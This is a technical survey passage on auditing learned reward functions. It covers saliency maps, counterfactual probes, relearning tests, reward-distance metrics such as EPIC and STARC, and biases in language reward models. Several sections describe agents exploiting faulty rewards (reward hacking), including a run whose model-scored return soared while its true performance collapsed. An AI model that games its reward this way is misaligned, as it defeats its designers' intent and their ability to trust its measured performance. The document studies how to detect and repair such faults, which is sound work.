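Reward maps and action-preference maps work best when the state space is small. If the reward model scores camera images or game screens, an auditor can't plot every possible input, but can still change one thing in an input and see whether the score changes. An input or trajectory deliberately altered in this way is called a counterfactual probe. The change is usually easy to make, but knowing which change to try is harder.

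### From a saliency map to a hand-made test

Michaud and colleagues first compute a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an input affects the reward. They use the map to form a hypothesis about what the reward model responds to, then test it with inputs they build by hand.

One kind of saliency map uses the gradient, the slope of the reward with respect to each number in the input:

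saliency of input i = |∂R/∂xᵢ|

For an image, xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. The slope describes only the effect of very small changes, so an input with a shallow slope can still affect the reward substantially if it varies a lot. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward for the robot arm that spun instead of reaching for its target rose only slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, but spinning produced speeds high enough to earn a large reward. An auditor should check the range of each input as well as the slope.

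An occlusion map hides one region of an image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Michaud and colleagues used a version that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, designed for studying game-playing agents. It mixes the original image I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = (1 − M)·I + M·A

The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it. The point's importance is the size of the difference between R(I) and R(I′), and repeating the calculation across the image gives a heat map. Greydanus and colleagues blur the region because a plain grey square would add edges and colours that might themselves change the output.

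Michaud and colleagues recommend gradients when each input number has its own meaning, as in a gridworld with one pixel per square. For Atari screens, where an object covers a block of pixels, they recommend occlusion. They also tried four more elaborate methods, which performed poorly.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

Michaud and colleagues' clearest example is an 11 × 11 gridworld named CoinFlipGoal. Each attempt starts with a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 for moving onto the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives two greyscale images, the state s before a move and the state s′ after it. The team trained this model directly on the true reward, using an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from noisy human judgements.

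The true reward depends on both images. When the agent reaches the goal, it covers the block, so only s shows where the goal was. But the gradient map showed that the reward model responded mainly to s′. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible in s′ and 1 otherwise. This shortcut always gives the right answer in CoinFlipGoal, because the only block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

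They tested the guess on transitions that could not occur in CoinFlipGoal:

| Altered input | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The results with no block and with two blocks match the guess. The guess may need a small correction, because the negative score suggests that the model subtracts something for visible goal blocks and doesn't just switch between 0 and 1.

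To test whether this reward would fail in a changed environment, Michaud and colleagues built a second world, TwoGoals, with a block in both corners. The model's outputs there were wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 at other times, but reaching a goal still scored higher. Agents trained on the model earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

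Michaud and colleagues imagine a different change, an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn no true reward.

The same shortcut could rule out a necessary strategy. Suppose the goal is behind a closed door and becomes visible only when the agent opens it. While the door is shut, the model gives a reward of about 1 per step, for a discounted total of about 20 at γ = 0.95 if the attempt never ends. Opening the door lowers the reward to about 0 until the agent reaches the goal, which gives 1 and ends the attempt. A competent agent would therefore leave the door shut. An auditor who had tested the model on the input with no goal block would have had good reason to expect this.

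### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward models for two Atari games, again on the true reward, which was 1 whenever the player scored. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the occlusion map highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display.

The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the model can detect a reward from the change in digits. But Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late for the model to use.

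To test this explanation, they removed the display from both games without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They also trained agents in both versions of each game:

| Game | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
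| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The map correctly predicted which model's outputs would change, but not how the agents would perform. In Seaquest, removing the feature the model relied on lowered its agent's return, but it lowered the return of the agent with the true reward even more. The table gives no measure of spread, so the rise from 41 to 58 percent may be chance. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the reward having become useless.

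Michaud and colleagues conclude that these tools are conservative, in that they flag many changes that don't alter the best policy. Saliency methods treat every change in the output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes every output but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but the policy a lot. In the corridor, charges of 2 and 2.5 look much alike on a map, but only the larger one rules out the detour at γ = 0.95.

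The tools can therefore also miss a harmful bias. Michaud and colleagues warn that a clean result may give engineers a false sense of security.

### How far to trust a saliency map

Saliency maps can find a feature that matters when there is one obvious shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of Atari screens that showed an expert's next move, then trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent played alike, but occlusion-based saliency maps clearly distinguished them. Of 31 students who watched videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout, 35.5 percent at first picked the agent without hints as the more robust, and 58.1 percent did after seeing the maps.

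A sensible-looking map is weaker evidence that a reward is sound. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX blanks out the score display before training, so its reward models can't take the Seaquest shortcut. In the maze game Hero, the occlusion map for one low-scoring screen highlighted the player's character, an explosion and a wall the player had failed to destroy, all of which seem relevant. The agent trained on that reward scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

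Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. In their own tests on the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often among the most salient parts of the screen. When they altered the score in four ways, the agent played worse to varying degrees but the saliency maps hardly changed, so the maps did not show how the agent was using the score.

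These experiments tested agents, but the advice also applies to reward models. Atrey and colleagues use saliency maps to form hypotheses and test each one by changing the state of the game, so that the new screen is one the game could produce. They also warn against changes that alter more than the tester intended. For example, to find out whether a Mountain Car reward penalises leftward motion, an auditor should reverse the velocity and keep the position fixed. Comparing a car on the left hill with one on the right would mix the effects of motion and position.

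### Changing the words and keeping the behaviour

Some robot reward models take a written goal as well as a video. An auditor can probe such a model by scoring the same video under two descriptions of the goal that mean the same thing. The scores should match, so a difference reveals an error even if the auditor doesn't know the true reward.

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 2,390 videos of real robots with 21,673 reworded goals. The models scored progress from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when the same video scored 1 or 2 under one wording of a goal and 4 or 5 under another. In one case, a video scored 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

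When the rewording turned a description of an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 contradicted itself on 30.0 percent of the videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.4 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the worst model, on 60.7 percent. A much smaller model trained specifically to score robot videos contradicted itself on 8.6 percent. The inconsistency matters in practice, since models with fewer contradictions also picked better trajectories from a fixed set, even when their average errors were similar.

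A low contradiction rate does not clear a model of bias against a necessary strategy. A model that marks down every detour, however the goal is worded, would pass this test perfectly. To find that fault, the auditor has to keep the goal fixed and change the behaviour. (For language reward models the equivalent is a pair of texts with and without a suspected feature, as in *RewardExplainer* (2026).)

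### Two paths from the same state

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automate the search for informative changes in behaviour. Their method takes a trajectory from an agent trained on the learned reward, picks a state along it, and generates a different path from that state. It then shows the user both paths with the average reward per step of each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves gets 2, which suggests that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

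Many alternative paths are possible, so the method gives each pair a quality score, which is a weighted sum of six criteria:

| Criterion | What scores well |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Paths that pass through similar states and use similar actions |
| Diversity | A pair unlike those the user has already seen |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
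| Realisticness | An alternative with a higher average reward than the original |
| Sparsity | Short paths |

The criteria conflict with each other. Validity, for example, conflicts with sparsity and proximity because longer and less similar paths tend to differ more in reward.

Wehner and colleagues search for good pairs in two ways. The more thorough is a tree search, which builds the alternative trajectory one action at a time. Before choosing each action, it runs ten rounds of simulation. In each round, it extends a promising trajectory, completes it with random moves, measures the quality of the resulting pair and updates its estimates. It repeats this search from every state in the original trajectory and keeps the best pair. To save time, it ignores any action to which the trained policy gives a probability of 0.003 or less.

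The simpler method, Deviate and Continue, makes three moves that depart from the original path and then follows the trained policy until a random stopping rule ends both paths. It took 5.5 seconds per pair, compared with 14.9 for the tree search.

They tested both methods on a gridworld of a burning building, in which the agent earns 10 for each person it rescues and 1 for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations and generated pairs of paths to explain it. They then trained a neural network on 800 of the pairs instead of showing them to people. The network received 46 hand-made features of each path, such as the average distance to the nearest person, and learned to predict the average rewards and the difference between them.

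The network's predictions on new pairs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. The tree search gave the best results, Deviate and Continue came next, and random paths were much worse. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, Deviate and Continue did best, so the tree search's advantage depends on who or what learns from the pairs.

This is fairly thin evidence for the method as an audit, since it covers only one learned reward in one environment. The experiments also tested a neural network instead of people, and the network can weigh 46 features at once, which a person can't do. They measured how well the network predicts rewards in general, and a network could do this well while missing one rare but decisive error. Large environments may be harder still, since Wehner and colleagues doubt that a manageable number of pairs could cover them. *Explaining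 Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

### Scoring the detour against the direct attempt

Comparing two paths from one state adapts well to necessary strategies. The auditor picks a state where the detour and the direct attempt separate, follows each to its end, and compares their discounted returns under the learned reward. In the corridor, one path goes left to open the gate and then right to the goal, while the other pushes against the shut gate. In Mountain Car, one path swings the car between the hills, while the other holds full throttle to the right.

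Sometimes comparing the scores of two trajectories reveals the fault immediately. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to pull a drawer open and 2 out of 5 to one that succeeded. In their survey of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could check gave the crash a higher return.

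The result depends on which failed attempt the auditor picks. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward correctly ranked a successful reach above an arm that only folded up, but it ranked an arm that folded and then spun above the successful reach. An auditor who tried only the folded arm would have missed this error. Tien and colleagues discovered the spinning by training an agent on the reward, and such relearning tests are a good source of failed attempts that score well.

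The result also depends on which successful attempt the auditor tests. In the corridor with a penalty of 2 for each move left, the quickest detour is worth 0.93. If the demonstrator pauses for four steps at the far end, the positive reward arrives later and the detour is worth −0.30, which is less than the 0 for pushing against the gate. The reward function doesn't rule out the strategy here, because the agent can skip the pause. The auditor should try to improve a losing detour before concluding that the reward function rules out the strategy.

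Comparing a single pair of trajectories can neither prove nor rule out that the reward is biased against a necessary strategy. Value iteration can determine this in a small environment, but in a large one the auditor can only keep looking for better detours and higher-scoring failures.

### Why average reward per step can mislead

Wehner and colleagues use average rewards so that longer paths don't score higher or lower just because of their length. Averaging makes sense for explaining what a reward responds to, but an agent maximises its return, and average reward and return can rank paths differently. The table shows the quickest detour in the corridor at γ = 0.95. Pushing against the gate scores 0 on both measures.

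| Charge per move left | Average reward per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −1.92 |

At penalties of 2.5 and 3, the detour has the better average, but an agent that maximises its discounted return will not take it, because it discounts the final reward by eight steps. The average includes that reward in full.

Averaging reward per step can also hide differences in return that are unrelated to discounting. In Gymnasium's Mountain Car, failures and quick successes both average −1 per step, although the successes have higher returns.

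Cutting the paths short causes another error. The tree search produced paths of only 2.76 steps on average. The first three steps of the corridor detour are all moves left, so with a penalty of 1 per move they average −1 and look worse than pushing against the gate, although the complete detour is worth 3.78. If the auditor can't follow a path to its end, they need to add the discounted value of the state where it stops to make the comparison fair. The three discounted penalties sum to −2.85, and the best return from position −3 with the gate open adds 6.63 after discounting, which gives the full 3.78.

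The failed attempt also has to run for as long as it would in practice. Both methods from Wehner and colleagues cut the original path to the same length as the alternative. In the corridor, a constant reward of 0.6 per step is enough to make staying put forever worth more than the detour. But over the first nine steps the detour is worth 11.07 and staying put only 4.44, so a comparison that stopped there would miss the problem.

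Knox and colleagues compared driving trajectories without discounting, which they regard in such tasks as an aid to the learning method and not as part of the problem. Leaving it out is reasonable when judging whether a reward expresses what its designer wants. But at a charge of 2.5 the undiscounted detour is worth 2.5, so the reward passes a check like theirs even though an agent with γ = 0.95 will stay at the start.

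### Finding a strategy that the policy never uses

The comparison needs a successful detour, and a generator that relies on the trained policy may never produce one. Suppose a penalty of 3 has taught the corridor agent to stay at the start, so that it moves left with probability 0.002. The tree search ignores actions this rare, so it never explores moving left from the start, however good the rest of the path might be.

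Deviate and Continue would do slightly better in the corridor. Its first move must lead to a different state from the original path, and at the start only moving left does that. But even if all three deviations go left, the path still needs six steps to reach the goal. It has a 55 percent chance of ending before each of those steps, so it reaches the goal less than 1 percent of the time. The swing in Mountain Car takes far more steps, so this method would almost never complete it.

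Some of the quality criteria make the problem worse. Sparsity favours short paths, and realisticness favours paths that the learned reward scores highly, which penalises any strategy that the reward underrates. Random paths don't depend on the policy or the criteria, but with three actions available at each step, a random path would make the nine moves of the detour in the right order only about once in 20,000 tries.

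The auditor therefore needs another source for the detour, such as a demonstration, a search for success alone, or behaviour generated from many different rewards. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the last method in *CRED* to choose which pairs of trajectories to show people when learning a reward. They point out that choosing from a fixed set of recorded trajectories limits the search to behaviour someone has already seen.

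CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a robot's route and the terrain it crosses. It keeps a range of plausible weights, samples some that differ widely, and finds the best trajectory for each. It then asks people to compare the pair of trajectories that should be most informative about the true weights. In simulations and a user study, it learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods.

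An auditor could reuse the generator to test a finished reward model. In the corridor, the sampled rewards might give penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for each move left. The detour is the best path under penalties of 0, 1 and 2, so the generator would produce it, and the auditor could then score it with the learned reward. This works only if the missing strategy is best under at least one sampled reward. If every sampled penalty were above 2.33, the generator would produce only trajectories that stay put.

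CRED also varies the environment, which could help when no sampled reward favours the detour. If the gate opened at −1 instead of −3, the detour would be one move left and four right. At a charge of 2.5, it would be worth 5.65, so even an agent trained on the biased reward would take it. The auditor would see that going left opens the gate and could then score the longer detour in the original corridor.

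## Checking the audit by training on the learned reward

An auditor who compares trajectories by hand finds a fault only if one of them is a failed attempt that scores well. A reinforcement learner searches for such attempts by itself. In a relearning test, the auditor freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch and measures that agent by the true reward. If the true reward is unknown, the auditor has to watch the agent to see whether it does the task. Knox and Stone ran such a test on 19 Mountain Car reward models, and no agent trained on them at γ = 1 got the car to the flag.

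A relearning test can also show that a reward that looks faulty still works for training. In the TwoGoals world of Michaud and colleagues, the reward model's outputs were wrong but the agents trained on it did well.

### Why the original agent can succeed where a new one fails

Researchers usually report the performance of the original agent, which trained while the reward model was still learning. That agent never had to learn from the final reward alone.

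Suppose the early versions of a reward model for the corridor are accurate, and the agent learns the detour. Nearly every new clip then shows the detour, so the comparisons no longer constrain the score for pushing against the shut gate. If that score drifts up to 0.6 per step, pushing forever is worth 12 at γ = 0.95, while the detour is worth 6.63. The original agent may keep making the detour because it has stopped trying anything else. A new agent starts by moving at random, so it soon finds the 0.6 reward and stays at the gate.

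Gleave and colleagues found a gap like this in PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They tested two versions of AIRL, a method that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations and trains an agent alongside it. The table shows average true returns, where higher is better.

| Reward | Original agent | New agents | New agents, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
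| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, scoring states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, scoring states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look as good as the true one when judged by how well their original agents perform. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable for the moves the original agent makes, but not for the different moves of an agent starting from scratch.

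Someone who needs only a working agent can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward. The failure matters when a designer wants to reuse the reward, for instance to train a larger agent or try a stronger learning algorithm.

### More practice for the original agent, worse results for new ones

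McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to find out what makes these failures worse. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

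With more training between rounds of feedback, the original agents earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. With 8 million steps between rounds, the original agent ran well for most of the process, so most clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the new agents did worse because a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet.

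They offer this as a hypothesis, and the effect isn't universal. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, longer training didn't clearly harm the new agents. They think gradual decline is unlikely in a small gridworld because the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

### Thin data coverage and ensembles

The cause is easier to see in the two-room gridworld. There, McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training the new agents by trial and error, so poor exploration can't explain the failures.

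The original agents mostly stayed in the room that the true reward favours, so few clips showed the other room. A single network could give high scores there by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse.

The failures disappeared when McKinney and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks. Each network learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their outputs on a common scale. Every new policy then did at least as well as its original agent, although the original agents hardly changed. Averaging works because five networks seldom make the same accidental error about the same square. If their errors are independent, the average's typical error is 1/√5, or about 45 percent, of a single network's.

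An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members share. If the people judging Mountain Car clips think that driving left is a mistake, all five networks will learn to give it a low score, and the average will be low too. If no clip shows the swing, the ensemble's score for it is still a guess, though a less erratic one than a single network's.

### Telling a bad reward from poor training

The HalfCheetah result does not show whether the rewards ranked bad running above good running or only made good running hard to learn. An auditor can investigate this by using the frozen reward to score both the failed agent's behaviour and a known successful trajectory, which the original agent can often supply. The auditor then compares the two returns, using the same discount factor and starting states for both.

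If the successful trajectory scores higher, the new agent has missed a return it could have earned, and the auditor should suspect exploration or optimisation. If the failed behaviour scores higher, the reward has ruled out the successful trajectory, and a better learner won't fix the problem. In the corridor, an agent that stays at the start earns 0. With a penalty of 2 for each move left, the detour earns 0.93, so an agent that doesn't take it has been poorly trained. Raising the penalty to 2.5 lowers the detour's return to −0.50, and the fault is then in the reward. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, the spinning arm earned 45.0 under the learned reward and the more successful agent earned 3.4, which also suggests a fault in the reward.

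Neither result is final, because a different failure or a quicker success could reverse the comparison. To check further, the auditor can start a new agent from a policy that already succeeds and continue training it on the frozen reward. If the reward has ruled out the strategy, a competent learner will stop using it.

Training several agents is also worthwhile. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes agents trained on a frozen reward model. In one run, the agent's return under the model rose far above any achievable true return, while its true performance collapsed. The other runs were unaffected, so the average barely showed the problem.

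The length of training can also change the audit's conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models trained on scores from two judges, which are also language models, and rates the trained models through head-to-head comparisons. The model trained with a judge that had been trained for the job peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the model trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542. An auditor who looked only at step 460 would have preferred the off-the-shelf judge.

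A learned reward can also pass this test and still be wrong. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training an agent takes compute and can give ambiguous results, so several researchers have tried to compare a learned reward with the true one directly. A useful distance between the two must first remove differences that don't affect the best policy. Shaping or rescaling can change every reward value without changing that policy, so subtracting one reward from the other isn't enough.

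EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes potential shaping by adjusting the reward for each transition (a state, an action and the next state):

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ·E[R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers their average by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the effect. The term for s′ cancels the rest of the shaping in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, which removes differences of scale:

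distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It also limits the regret, which here means the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16·K·‖R‖₂·distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K measures coverage. At every step, each transition may be at most K times as likely under either reward's best policy as it is in the sample. The bound is loose. With K and ‖R‖₂ both 1 and γ = 0.95, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 3.2.

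The corridor example shows why a distance between rewards can't replace comparing returns. Suppose the learned reward penalizes moving left, and the sample weights all 27 state-action pairs equally. The EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.12 for a penalty of 1, 0.21 for a penalty of 2 and 0.26 for a penalty of 2.5. At γ = 0.95, the detour stops being worthwhile between penalties of 2 and 2.5, but the distance doesn't jump there. At γ = 0.8, even the penalty of 1 rules out the detour, although its distance is the smallest of the three.

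### Impossible transitions and few samples

EPIC draws the next state at random, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible moves, such as a car jumping from the valley floor to the flag in one step. This makes EPIC's guarantee hold even if the dynamics change. But a learned reward was not trained on such moves, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) propose DARD, a variant of EPIC that draws next states from a model of the environment, so it scores only moves that are possible or nearly so. They compared the two distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. New agents trained on a reward model fitted to numerical rewards averaged a return of 82.3, while those trained on a model fitted to preferences averaged 32.8. EPIC wrongly placed the preference model closer to the true reward, at 0.165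 against 0.182. DARD ordered the two models correctly, at 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the other.

DARD has no proven bound on regret. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. This could be a problem in Mountain Car, where a single step changes the car's position by at most 0.07.

STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, removes one more harmless difference, the transfer of reward between the possible outcomes of an action. One version picks any fixed policy, computes the value V(s) of following it from each state, and replaces each reward by

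E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where the average is over the outcomes of action a. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, assuming finitely many states and actions. The lower bound means that a distant reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but neither of them need be the best one, so the reward can still train a good agent. In the corridor, a penalty of 1 makes succeeding slowly, with many needless moves to the left, score worse than staying put, but the quickest detour still scores best.

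| Distance | What it removes | What it guarantees about regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scale and constant shifts | An upper bound for optimal policies, given good coverage |
| DARD | The same, using transitions that are possible or nearly so | No proven bound |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and transfers between an action's outcomes | Upper and lower bounds on the worst case |

Skalse and colleagues compared reward distances with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less accurate. In Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the correct value was 0. The estimates still put five hand-made rewards in the expected order, so they are better for ranking rewards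 than for judging one alone. For comparison, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing the values for STARC can take as much work as learning a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. They also show that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the sample contains only a few of the possible transitions. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms to the shaping correction to handle such samples. In their tests, SRRD was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent, but this doesn't show that it predicts regret better.

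Calculating any of these distances requires a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is usually unavailable outside test environments. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a careful substitute on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, the learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. But nobody can measure ε without the true reward. They also suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods and trusting larger groups more, but this won't expose a false belief shared by everyone who provided the data.

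### Low error on the data, high regret

A small distance is reassuring only if the sample includes the transitions that matter. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward for PointMaze called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's movements and 0.017 on random movements. By either measure it looked better than the reward learned from preferences, which produced good agents. Agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. A mixture of expert and random movements reached the spot more often and raised the distance to 0.397.

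The corridor reward that gives 0.6 for pushing against the gate works the same way. If it is correct for every other move and pushes make up one in a thousand steps in the data, its average error is only 0.0006. But the best policy under this reward pushes forever and loses the whole 6.63. If pushes were one step in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the loss would be the same. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves more generally that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

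The result depends on how often the risky move appears in the data. Pushing forever beats the detour only if the reward for a push exceeds 0.33. If pushes make up one step in ten, an average error below 0.033 is enough to rule out this failure. If they make up one step in a thousand, the error has to be below 0.00033. Coverage affects the EPIC bound in the same way. For an agent that always pushes, K must be at least 10 when pushes are one step in ten and at least 1,000 when they are one in a thousand. If the data contain no pushes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

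### Repairing a faulty reward with more feedback

Once an auditor has found a fault, the designer can collect more comparisons aimed at it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a method for doing this. It starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g

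In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between that agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few demonstrations. It then refits g. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the refit favors leaving both trajectories' scores unchanged. When the ranking is wrong, it favors lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's, which suits rewards that score some trajectories too highly. These preferences weaken as more comparisons are collected.

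Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method with simulated preferences on four tasks:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment above health | 1,521 |
| Merging self-driving cars into traffic | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
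| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |

By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative tested on all four tasks, over three runs each. Learning a reward from scratch was less stable. In the tomato world, after 1,800 comparisons, one reward function learned this way gave credit for every entry into a tomato square, because the preferred trajectories had always visited more of them. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato and left the others dry.

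Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran relearning tests on the repaired rewards for the first three tasks, and the new agents performed nearly as well as possible. Much longer training improved the results for the pandemic task but eventually made the insulin agents perform worse. They therefore advise training new agents for about as many steps as the repair process used.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a reward that rules out a necessary strategy. They altered the tomato reward to penalise visits to three of the nine tomato squares, all of which the agent has to visit. The method still reached nearly optimal performance, but it needed more comparisons than with the overgenerous reward.

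Lowering scores can restore an underrated strategy, because only differences between scores matter. In the corridor with a charge of 2.5, taking 0.03 off the reward for each step spent waiting or pushing is enough to make the detour the best choice again. But this only works if the comparisons include the detour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as their usual ones on these tasks. It would probably do worse in Mountain Car, where random driving almost never reaches the flag, so most comparisons would be between two failures. A reference policy that already makes the swing would work better there.

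## Finding biases in language reward models

When developers use a reward model to train a chat model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The reward model reads both and returns a single score. The usual method treats that score as the entire return, so the discount factor and the length of a detour no longer matter. A reward model rules out a necessary behaviour if, on a prompt that calls for it, every response with the behaviour scores lower than some response that fails the user. (Training usually also penalises the chat model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, so a small difference in score may have little effect.)

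The comparison is simpler than in Mountain Car, but there are too many options to lay out in a grid. A reward model built on Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, processes text as tokens (words, parts of words and symbols) from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so there are about 10⁵¹¹ different responses of 100 tokens. An auditor has to choose which responses to score, and that choice limits which errors the audit can find.

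### Scoring every one-word answer

There are few enough one-word answers that a reward model can score all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open-source reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The scores show each model's preferences over every action (token) in a single state (the prompt).

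The rankings differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. One ranked "LOVE" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words, slurs and swear words, while the other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect this is because such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected, unsafe responses in the training data.

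A low score for an odd answer isn't necessarily an error, so the auditor needs a standard of comparison. Christian and colleagues took theirs from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had compared things, people and concepts from Wikipedia about 1.8 million times. They scored the same items with the reward models, using a slightly reworded prompt, and compared the rankings. These are some of the items that the models ranked much lower than people did, out of more than 7,000:

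| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

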